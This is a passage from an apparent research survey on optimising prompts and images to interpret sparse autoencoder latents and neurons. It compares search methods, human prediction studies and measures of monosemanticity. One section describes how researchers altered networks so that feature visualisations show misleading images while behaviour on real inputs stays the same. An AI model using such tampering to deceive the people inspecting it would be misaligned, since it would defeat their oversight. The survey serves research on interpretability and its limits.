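Graham and colleagues describe two latents for which prompt search corrected the information on Neuronpedia. The strongest dataset examples for one suggested it responded mainly to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants found prompts naming famous people from the past that activated it more strongly. The latent may therefore respond to famous people in general, and the examples may have favoured recent ones because they appear more often in the corpus.

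The other latent had a misleading description. It fires mostly on the number "1", which GPT-4o missed because it followed the description. EPO, which does not use the description, found prompts that activated the latent strongly.

The prompts widened the interpretation in the first case and narrowed it in the second. Both are selected examples, so they don't show how often stored descriptions are wrong. A stronger test would be to rewrite a description after reading the optimised prompts, then check whether it predicts the latent's activations on new text better than the old one. The celebrity latent should also be tested on ordinary sentences, because a few unusually effective names could raise its maximum activation without being typical of what activates it.

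### ADAPT's benchmark of 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues used a larger and more systematic sample of 81 latents from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25 of 26. They used ContextBench's three properties but calculated them from Neuronpedia's data instead of judging them by hand. Locality, for instance, is the share of a latent's total activation in a passage that falls on its strongest token, averaged over passages. A latent with activations of 8, 1 and 1 on three tokens has a locality of 0.8 for that passage.

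The comparison is based on the highest activation each method reached, regardless of how fluent the prompt was. For each pair of methods, the table shows the better one and the share of latents on which it reached the higher activation.

| Better method | Compared with | Share of latents won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
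| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better than GCG in the last ones. ADAPT matched or beat every other method's average ratio in all six layers. The researchers also ranked each optimised prompt against the latent's 15 strongest distinct dataset examples, using fifth place as an arbitrary cut-off for success. By that measure, ADAPT succeeded on many latents where GCG failed, and the reverse was rare.

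### Why GCG wins one comparison and loses the other

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in this benchmark, but EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The scoring explains part of the difference. Cardoso and colleagues scored prompts by raw activation, so the scoring did not penalise GCG's gibberish. EPO used its six places for different balances between activation and fluency, but fluency did not raise a prompt's score.

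Graham and colleagues counted only prompts within their fluency range. About 60% of GCG's prompts fell outside it, and GCG produced no valid prompt for about a fifth of the Gemma latents.

The two teams also ran GCG differently. Cardoso and colleagues optimised six prompts independently and kept the best. Graham and colleagues ran GCG on one prompt at a time but gave EPO a population of eight. This probably mattered a lot, because EPO had the higher average ratio even when Graham and colleagues ignored fluency (3.33 against 2.18). EPO's average includes prompts it kept for their fluency despite lower activation, so the fluency filter can't fully explain GCG's poor result.

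The outcome also depends on how a latent's activations are summarised over a prompt. When Graham and colleagues optimised and scored the mean over all tokens instead of the maximum, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, even within the fluency range. They noticed a group of GCG prompts with high mean activation and fairly low cross-entropy. Some of these may repeat a trigger many times, which would raise the mean and make each repetition easier to predict.

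Neither benchmark therefore shows that either method is better in general. GCG is a reasonable choice for finding a latent's highest activation if it can run from several starting prompts, while EPO is suited to finding readable text that activates the latent.

### Whether the prompts should be fluent

Thompson and colleagues added a fluency term because a person has to interpret the resulting prompts. They found that measuring fluency with a larger language model made the prompts easier to understand.

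Graham and colleagues give four further reasons. They expect fluent prompts to be more likely to occur when people use the model, harder to detect, more revealing of how the model works, and more representative of the general pattern behind an activation. The first two matter to someone looking for realistic text that could trigger harmful behaviour. The other two concern what a latent responds to, and the researchers assume them without testing them separately.

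Cardoso and colleagues doubt that feature visualisation needs fluency. They point out that researchers who attack language models want fluent text partly to get past filters that block improbable text. An attack can also change the model's output by several routes, while a search for a latent's activation already specifies which internal quantity to change. They then tested two ways a fluency penalty might still help.

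One possibility was that the penalty steers the search away from dead ends. GCG was tested with penalties of four strengths, from 0.3 to 9, on 50 latents, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties led to lower activations across the whole set. This counts against a constant penalty, but the test did not cover a penalty applied mainly in later rounds, as in ADAPT.

The other possibility was that the penalty makes prompts clearer. The three raters who scored prompts for 60 latents, one of them an author of the paper, were comparing plain GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT. They saw the three prompts for each latent in random order, next to its explanation and dataset examples, and used this scale:

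1. The prompt has no discernible pattern.
2. It is in the right general area, but otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern makes sense given the explanation and examples, but isn't apparent from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clear but differs from the examples, for instance by being in another language.
5. The pattern is obvious and matches the examples.

The raters agreed moderately well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The penalty made no significant difference to the average rating and seemed only to pull ratings slightly towards the middle. Clarity correlated with activation instead (0.645 for plain GCG). ADAPT's prompts were significantly clearer than those of the other two methods.

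This is the only direct test of the dispute in these studies, and it weakens the case for using a fluency penalty to aid interpretation. However, the raters already knew what each latent was supposed to respond to. Thompson and colleagues had in mind someone still trying to work that out, and readable text may help that person more. A test in which raters saw only the prompts and had to guess what each latent responds to would be closer to that use.

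The penalty may also have been too weak to make much difference. Fifty of the 60 latents came from the last three layers in the sample, where activations tend to be much larger. At a penalty of 1, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 12 to 5 makes up for a drop in activation of up to 7. That is 7% of the maximum for a latent whose strongest dataset example reaches 100, but 70% for one whose strongest example reaches 10. If the penalised prompts were hardly more fluent than the others, similar ratings are to be expected.

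Most of these latents were also difficult ones, for which GCG often fails to find the pattern. Making a prompt more fluent doesn't make it clear if it lacks the trigger. ADAPT's success doesn't show whether fluency helps either, because the method combines higher activations with a late fluency penalty.

Shabalin and colleagues showed that a fluency score doesn't guarantee a useful prompt. Many latents depended only on the few tokens just before the one they fired on. A stronger penalty made the earlier text more fluent, but that text did little to help interpret the latent.

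*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* used EPO to steer models away from behaviours such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Some searches targeted a direction built from the encoder directions of several latents. The prompts with the strongest effects were often fragmented, incoherent or a mixture of languages. The researchers therefore treated low cross-entropy as a sign that a prompt resembled the model's training text, not that people could read it.

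Optimised prompts also seem to put a model into an unusual internal state. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that classifiers learned to distinguish optimised prompts from natural ones using the model's activations on the last token. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones, or from other natural prompts. A latent's response to an optimised prompt might partly reflect this state, which would be a reason to prefer text closer to ordinary language. Comparing fluent and unfluent prompts optimised for the same latent would test this more directly.

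The evidence so far favours searching for prompts without a fluency constraint, then looking for more readable versions of them. If the latent still activates strongly on a readable version, the trigger doesn't depend on gibberish. If activation drops sharply, the original prompt may have relied on something that ordinary text rarely contains.

### Activating two latents together

Shabalin and colleagues used prompt search to look for text that activates two latents on the same token, one for legal cannabis and one for Wonder Woman. EPO succeeded only when they gave fluency very little weight, and neither latent reached its individual maximum.

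Cardoso and colleagues repeated the idea with ADAPT, using the same formula to favour balanced activations. They worked with four latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Two respond to broad subjects (the Marvel films and magnets). The other two respond to narrow sets of tokens, one to words such as "bit" and "little" and one to "syn" and its variants.

| Pair | What the prompt contained |
|---|---|
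| Marvel films and "bit" | "Avengers", with "bits" at the end |
| "syn" and magnets | "magnetism", with "syn" at the end |
| Marvel films and magnets | "Stark magnet", followed by a few ordinary words |

ADAPT scores the last token, which explains the form of the first two prompts. The prompt for the narrow latent has to end with the token that latent responds to, while the broad latent can respond to earlier words. In the third prompt, "Stark" presumably refers to Tony Stark, the Marvel character Iron Man, so two neighbouring words cover both subjects.

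The search failed for some pairs of latents. If two latents each respond only to their own token, there may be no single token that activates both. Cardoso and colleagues report success with pairs of one narrow and one broad latent, although their third example combines two broad ones. They describe the experiment as brief, and three successful prompts are too few to establish how often the method works. The experiment does show that a prompt search can test whether two latents are compatible without needing a corpus that contains the right combination.

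### Neurons and latents in the same model

None of these studies ran the same prompt search on both neurons and latents in one model, and a search of preprints found no other study that did. Thompson and colleagues used neurons in Pythia-12B, while the later benchmarks used only latents in Gemma and Llama. The studies also differ in prompt length, number of rounds and choice of units, so comparing their prompts can't show whether latents are more monosemantic than neurons.

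High activations can't show that a latent has one subject either. Thompson and colleagues optimised prompts that activated neuron 1000 more strongly than any dataset example they found, but the neuron responded to a mixture of things even at its highest activations. EPO's win rate of about 95% on latents therefore shows only that the search works.

The latents in both benchmarks come from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues argued that individual coordinates there have no special status. A fair comparison between neurons and latents would need an SAE trained on the neurons of an MLP layer, like the one Bricken and colleagues used. Researchers could then run the same search several times on randomly chosen neurons and latents from that layer, and ask people who don't know which is which to judge how many subjects each unit's prompts contain.

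## Optimised inputs compared with dataset examples

Finding the dataset examples that activate a unit most strongly is simpler than optimising an input, so optimisation needs a reason for the extra work. Researchers have offered several reasons and tested some of them by asking people to predict what a unit responds to. These experiments used channels in image models, not sparse autoencoder latents.

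### The argument for optimising

Cardoso and colleagues give four reasons for using optimised inputs. A searched corpus is usually smaller than the model's training data, so it may lack good examples. Features that tend to occur together in the corpus are hard to tell apart. Optimisation can pursue complex objectives, such as activating several latents at once. Finally, a constructed input causes the activation, whereas patterns in a fixed corpus may be coincidental. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already argued in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates causes from things that accompany them and is more flexible than searching a dataset.

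Nguyen and colleagues point out that there are so many possible images that any collection will lack many informative ones. Prompt searches have found triggers that a dataset scan would probably miss, such as the misspelling "exmaple", and ContextBench includes a latent whose stored examples made it look narrower than it was. But a scan records every latent in one pass, while each search covers only one. Cardoso and colleagues' searches took about 80 seconds each, so covering all 16,000 or so latents in one of their SAEs would take about 15 days on a single graphics processor. Searching takes less compute than scanning for a few new directions that nobody has scanned for.

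The premise about correlated features is harder to assess. If the photographs that activate a unit most show birds on branches, a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. An optimised image starts from noise, so a branch should appear only if it raises the activation. However, the methods that make images look natural can add a branch even if it doesn't. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a spectrum from unregularised noise to dataset examples. Methods that produce more realistic images carry a greater risk of misleading correlations.

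"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) gives an example in which both kinds of image helped. A single optimised image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. Among several images optimised to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed more likely to respond to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and one of them showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

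An optimised image may also show features that aren't specific to its target. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image optimised for a classifier's "hartebeest" output is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. A search can instead maximise the target's share of the layer's activity,

$$s_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

With only these two outputs, activations of 10 for hartebeest and 9 for impala give hartebeest a share of 0.73, while 8 and 3 give it 0.993. The search would therefore select the second image, even though its hartebeest activation is lower. The same objective could separate latents with similar triggers. However, suppressing the alternatives is often easier than showing the target, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better-looking images by maximising the raw output.

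The claim that optimisation is more flexible than searching a dataset is well supported. A corpus search can find text that activates two latents together, but such text may be very rare. If each latent fires independently on one token in 1,000, both fire on about one in a million. A corpus of ten million tokens would contain about ten cases, and few of those would be strong. Optimisation has produced prompts for some pairs of latents, though not all, and images for pairs of neurons, but these are selected successes. In one case, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic.

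Taken literally, the causal premise favours neither optimised inputs nor dataset examples. The network computes the activation from the input, so a photograph that activates a unit causes that activation just as an optimised image does. A person needs to know which part of the input is responsible. Cardoso and colleagues add that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, but that doesn't show that people correctly identify causes from optimised inputs, which has to be tested with people.

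### Predicting a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied the question with a prediction task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a particular InceptionV1 channel strongly and one that activated it very little, and had to identify which activated it more. As a guide, they also saw reference images for that channel, either other photographs or images optimised with the 2017 method. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

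| Participants | Reference images shown | Accuracy with optimised images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| 23 | Nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| 23 | One strongest | 64% | 73% |

Participants did little better than chance without any reference images, so the optimised images helped. Photographs helped more. This surprised the researchers, who had included them as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

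Expertise made no significant difference. It also mattered little whether the researchers chose channels at random or picked ones that looked especially interpretable, which weakens the suspicion that published images are unrepresentative. But that comparison had only ten participants and could have missed a moderate difference.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as explanations, because participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to predict how units behave on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but testing on photographs means the task can't separate causes from correlates. Suppose a channel responds to branches and its strongest photographs all show birds on branches. A participant who thinks it detects birds would still usually pick the right photograph.

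### Identifying the cause

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the causal claim more directly in a follow-up experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

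The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each of them one type of reference image or none. Accuracy was about 67% with optimised images and 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Participants who saw no references still reached 60%. The two lead authors also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

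The reference images gave a modest advantage over no references, and they beat two simple rules by about four points at most. Always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object was more visible was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose covered area had less variation.

This is evidence against the claim that optimised images reveal causes better than photographs do, at least when the distinction is coarse. A 90-pixel square covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 image, so it might hide both a dog's eye and much of its face. Smaller or differently shaped patches might show a difference that this experiment could not. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the patches' fixed size and shape limited the experiment's precision.

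### Other networks and weaker activations

InceptionV1 might have been an unlucky choice of test network, although researchers had developed much of feature visualisation on it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the prediction task on nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, of which about 76,000 passed every quality check. Participants scored about 80% with photographs, and lower with optimised images on every network tested with them. The researchers made no optimised images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

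One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimised images were significantly more helpful than those for an ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that adversarial patterns are part of the problem. But photographs were far more helpful even for this network. All three experiments used versions of the 2017 method, so MACO's images might do better.

So far, participants had compared a unit's most and least activating photographs. The researchers then used less extreme photographs for two of the networks, while keeping the same references. They first drew the strong photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, a level that about 10,000 images in a dataset of a million would exceed. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

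A unit's top dataset examples are also a poor guide to its moderate activations. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem in the language model BERT, which they called an interpretability illusion. The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in one corpus could suggest a single simple concept, while those in another corpus suggested a different one. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any ordinary corpus. The illusion also affected linear combinations of neurons, so choosing a direction in activation space as the target doesn't prevent it.

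One remedy is to test an interpretation on several corpora. Another is to sample examples across the whole range of activations, as Gorton did with InceptionV1's latents. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concede that this is a major advantage of dataset examples, since optimisation usually shows only extreme cases. Optimising for a lower activation would not necessarily help, because if a unit reaches 10 for cats and 5 for cars, aiming for 5 could produce a faint cat instead of a car.

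### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether an optimised image has to reflect what a unit does on photographs. They called a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant data. They then built networks in which this happens.

Their first method exploits the fact that a search starts from noise, so every image it passes through looks different from a photograph. They trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a search. Then they combined it with two existing units of InceptionV1, for example a feather unit $F$ and a donut unit $D$. With $k$ as a large constant, the circuit works like this:

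$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

With $k = 100$, a photograph of a feather with $F = 8$ and $D = 0$ gives $B = 0$ and $C = 8$, so the new unit $A$ behaves exactly like the feather unit. During a search, $E$ is 0, which switches $C$ off and makes $A$ equal to $D$. The search therefore produces a donut for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. The researchers applied the same method to every unit in the last layer, and in one version the units' optimised images showed the Mona Lisa. Altering the whole layer reduced InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

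Their second method needs no classifier. It adds extra filters to a layer of ResNet-50, with biases so negative that the filters stay inactive on ordinary photographs. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, and this extra activation switches the filters on. The filters then determine the direction of the optimisation instead of the original unit. All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

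Both methods require someone to tamper with the network. To find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared the units that respond to an optimised image with those that respond to photographs of the same class. If an image optimised for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. The similarity between two photographs of the same class is the most one could expect. They found that the network processed optimised images along largely different paths from photographs.

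"Don't Trust Your Eyes" concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The results of prediction experiments do not support so strong a conclusion. People who saw only optimised images predicted responses to photographs with up to 82% accuracy, which would be impossible if optimised images and photographs had nothing in common. An optimised image can follow an unusual path through a network and still contain a pattern that matters in photographs.

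Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. A simple case shows why. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, and the search keeps the image's size fixed at $\|x\| = \rho$, the result is

$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

From this image we can recover every weight up to a common scale, so we can predict how the unit ranks any two photographs. But this works only because we already know the unit is a weighted sum. If we didn't, the image would show us where the function peaks, but we couldn't infer its values for other inputs.

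### What carries over to latents

The theoretical limit applies to latents too, because a latent is also a function of the input. The SAE adds a weighted sum and a threshold, but the network beneath it is as complicated as before.

The silent filters should also affect the images optimised for SAE latents. They don't change the layer's activations on ordinary photographs, so an SAE trained on those activations would learn the same latents. Optimising an image for one of those latents would involve the altered layer and could activate the filters. A high SAE reconstruction error on the optimised image might reveal the tampering, a check that isn't available with a single neuron. Geirhos and colleagues tested neither possibility.

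It is less clear whether people would again find photographs more helpful. Zimmermann and colleagues say their approach assumes that individual units represent features. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, nine photographs may show both, while the optimised images may show only cats. Some of the photographs' advantage could come from this difference, and that part would shrink with monosemantic latents. Any advantage that comes from the strange appearance of optimised images should remain. Running the task on channels and latents from the same layer, with both kinds of reference, would help separate these explanations. Cardoso and colleagues' ratings can't answer this question for language models, because the raters saw both kinds of evidence together.

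Sparsity alone might not make latents easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations were and how interpretable it was. However, an SAE also learns new directions as well as making activations sparse. Their harder task would also need changing for latents, because a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of images has an activation of zero at the 99th percentile. The researchers would have to choose test images from those on which the latent is active.

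### Latents active in the wrong place

Dataset examples of vision latents usually come with a map of where the latent is active. In a vision transformer, the cause of the activation can lie outside the most active patch, although people often assume that patch contains it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a CLIP latent, which the researchers named "Despair", that was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Attribution traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and the latent fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

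The researchers inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the patches that attribution identified. They found few before layer 9, and those were active only on the token that summarises the whole image. The proportion peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where the mismatched latents included abstract ones such as "three".

With 100 latents, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 22%, and the judgements were subjective. The first 100 latents may also be unusual because they come from a Matryoshka SAE, which trains its earliest latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest. This tends to make the earliest latents more general.

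When the researchers pasted attributed patches onto a blank image, the patches selected with AttnLRP restored the latent's activation best. AttnLRP is an attribution method that traces the activation back through the transformer's attention layers. The test supports a causal claim about these patches without requiring an optimised image. Like a heat map, it doesn't show which property of a patch matters, and a mostly blank image is an unusual input.

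### Changing a latent and redrawing the image

Two latents can be active on the same patches of the same photographs and still represent different properties, such as a pattern's presence and its density. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, try to tell them apart by changing a latent and redrawing the image. They multiply the latent's activation $f_i$ by a factor $\gamma$ and adjust the patch's activation vector $h$ to match:

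$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,f_i\,d_i.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 leaves the latent's contribution unchanged, 0 removes it, and 3 triples it. The method adds only the resulting difference to the original vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result. It changes only the patches that account for most of the latent's activation. A separate decoder, trained to generate images from the vision model's patch vectors, then turns the altered vectors into a picture.

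The photographs that activated one latent most and least strongly suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Raising the latent turned the tail white in the redrawn image, which suggested that it represented colour.

Gu and colleagues tested the method with a task much like Borowski and colleagues'. They selected 1,000 latents and five pairs of photographs for each. The two photographs in a pair had similar overall representations but very different activations of the latent. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, had to use different kinds of evidence to predict which photograph activated the latent more. These are its accuracies for latents of the vision model DINOv3 on two datasets of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet.

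| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Strongest examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Strongest examples and redrawn images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Redrawn images improved accuracy by one or two points on the birds and cars, but not on ImageNet. Weakly activating examples helped much more and need no extra tools. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study also said these images were important to their decisions. Researchers usually show an optimised image without weakly activating images for contrast, so some of its ambiguity may come from how it is presented.

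As with other kinds of steering, the redrawn image shows the effect of the decoder direction, which may differ from what triggers the latent. Gu and colleagues checked whether the latent's activation moved in the intended direction. For latents of individual patches, it did so in only 64.4% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. A change in the redrawn image is therefore weak evidence of what triggers the latent unless the latent's activation also moves as intended.

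Latents that summarise the whole image were more reliable, at 87.0%. The drawing decoder can't use the summary token, so Gu and colleagues used gradients to find the patch latents that most influenced each summary latent. They changed the patches along a combination of those latents' decoder directions. Following the raw gradient instead made the redrawn image collapse after a small change, much as unregularised gradient ascent on pixels produces noise. Keeping to directions the SAE had learned allowed larger and more selective changes.

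Gu and colleagues did not include optimised images in the evidence they gave the model. Adding them to the same task would allow a direct comparison with dataset examples on latents, which the experiments with people did not include.

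## What monosemantic means and how it is measured

Researchers check whether a unit is monosemantic in different ways. Some look only at the inputs that activate it most strongly, while others consider every input that activates it. A unit can pass one check and fail another, and an optimised input is evidence for only some of these checks.

### Peak, purity and coverage

Someone who calls a unit "a cat latent" could be making any of three claims. The peak claim is that the inputs that activate it most strongly all show cats. The purity claim is that every input that activates it shows a cat. The coverage claim is that it activates whenever a cat is present.

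Suppose a latent activates on 1,000 photographs in a dataset, and the 20 strongest all show cats. The peak claim holds. If only 600 of the 1,000 show cats, purity is 60%. If the dataset contains 3,000 photographs of cats, coverage is 20%. (Statisticians call purity precision and coverage recall.)

An optimised input mainly supports the peak claim, and even then part of its activation may come from something that real inputs never contain. It can count against purity, as an optimised car would here, but it can't establish purity, because a search for the maximum misses weaker responses. It provides no evidence of coverage, because the search looks for inputs that activate the latent and so misses cats that don't. Testing coverage requires a set of cat photographs collected without using the latent.

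If a latent responds most strongly to cats and almost as strongly to cars, the cars can stay hidden unless some optimisation runs stop at the lower peak. If one run in ten does so, the chance that ten independent runs all miss the cars is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. With 30 runs, it falls to about 4%. But a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring image will still discard the car images.

### Several images for one unit

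Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, introduced the first systematic method for showing the different kinds of image that activate a neuron. They mention one forerunner from 2015, which blocked part of the gradient's path through the network and revealed two kinds of image per output neuron. Random starting images had usually led to the same result, so they took their starting images from a dataset. For an output neuron of an ImageNet classifier, the method has five steps:

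1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the neuron's class through the network and record a late layer's activation vector for each.
2. Reduce each vector from 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a plane.
3. Divide the photographs into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average.

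For the "grocery store" neuron, the method produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", it produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, whereas a single search could mix the colours. For neurons inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 of 50,000 images that activated each neuron most. Neurons in later layers responded to more varied images.

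The method produces ten images however many meanings a neuron has, so a person has to decide which images belong together. Red and green peppers are clearly one subject, but apples and a shopfront are harder to group. The classifier gave some of the images optimised for "grocery store" a higher probability of being "custard apple" or "fig".

Starting from photographs also makes the method depend on a dataset, so it is unlikely to reveal a subject that the dataset lacks. Traces of the starting photograph may survive in the result. The diversity term that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a year later needs no dataset, but it rewards any difference between images, including differences that don't affect the unit.

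Both approaches would work on latents. Researchers could look for a weak second meaning by clustering inputs from the latent's whole activation range, rather than only those that activate it most strongly. An average of several photographs may not activate the latent, and the search would then have to begin with the pre-activation.

### How broad one theme can be

A latent's purity depends on how someone describes its theme. The InceptionV1 latent that still responds to two curve orientations is pure if the theme is "curves" but impure if the theme is "curves at this angle". The inputs alone can't settle which description is right. Checking whether later layers treat the two orientations differently would help, because if they do, the latent combines two features that the network distinguishes.

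A similar problem arises when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations. A latent in the smaller dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in the larger one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. A constructed example shows why training favours it. Suppose photographs of terriers produce the activation vector $u + 0.3v$ and photographs of poodles produce $u - 0.3v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with one latent for dogs can use $u$, which leaves a squared error of 0.09 on every photograph. An SAE with two can give each breed its own latent and reconstruct both vectors exactly, still with only one latent active at a time. With a typical sparsity penalty, splitting lowers the loss whenever the dictionary has spare latents, even if the difference between the breeds is unimportant.

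A latent for dogs and a narrower one for terriers can both be perfectly pure, and each would give a clean optimised image. Even a latent that activates on only one photograph is pure, but it reveals almost nothing about the network. Comparing the purity of two dictionaries is therefore misleading unless their latents are about equally broad.

### Gaps in coverage

Some latents stay inactive on inputs that clearly have their theme. One cause is absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named and studied in 2024. It occurs when a latent for a narrower theme also represents the broader one, so the broader theme's latent can stay inactive.

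Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). If we ignore everything else about the words, most S words produce the vector (1, 0) and "short" produces (1, 1). An SAE could reconstruct "short" with two latents, one for each feature, both with an activation of 1. It could also use a single latent with the decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the single latent lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, so training favours it.

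The latent for S words must now stay inactive on "short". An encoder direction of (1, −1) achieves this, since it gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". A prompt search on this latent would find many S words but never "short", which only lowers the activation. Both the search results and the strongest dataset examples would make the latent look like a perfect detector of S words. Only a test on a list of S words chosen without reference to the latent would show that it misses "short".

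### Families with no natural boundaries

Some properties vary continuously, so any division into separate themes is partly arbitrary. *Structuring Sparsity* made this argument about curve orientation in InceptionV1. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined similar cases in the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

Researchers wrote sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a year. The resulting activation vectors lay on curved, low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. The days, for instance, formed a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical vector for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

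An SAE can represent the same loop with different numbers of latents. Suppose the loop is a circle of radius one and only one latent may be active at a time. With 12 latents spaced 30° apart, no point is more than 15° from the nearest decoder direction, so the largest error is $\sin 15° \approx 0.26$. With 36 latents, the largest error falls to $\sin 5° \approx 0.09$. In both cases each latent covers one stretch of the circle and would look monosemantic, but the number of latents reflects the size of the dictionary rather than how many things the model represents.

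Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement shattering. They contrast it with capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents is active across the whole shape and their relative strengths give the position on it. Capture uses few latents, but each would look less monosemantic on its own. For example, a latent that responds to every day of the week by different amounts has no narrow theme, even though the group represents the days cleanly.

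In practice they found something between the two, many latents with overlapping ranges, which they call dilution. They trained SAEs of five designs and measured how well small groups of latents could reconstruct each shape. On average, adding latents kept improving reconstruction well beyond the number that the shape's dimensions required. For the shape representing years, most SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which activated on one year in every ten. A prompt optimised for a last-digit latent might contain only "1987", and a reader could easily conclude that the latent responds to that year or to the 1980s.

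To find latents that belong together, the researchers fitted a statistical model from physics, the Ising model, to which latents were active at the same time:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often the latent activates. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to activate together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the other latents. Capture should produce mostly positive couplings within a group, and shattering should produce strongly negative ones. The researchers used the method to find groups for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found a group they had not been looking for, which represents measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They call the method a workaround because latents with mixed responses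 blur the groups.

They deliberately chose properties that vary continuously, so their results don't show how many latents belong to such families. For latents that do, showing the whole family's optimised inputs side by side would be more informative than showing any one of them.

### The Monosemanticity Score

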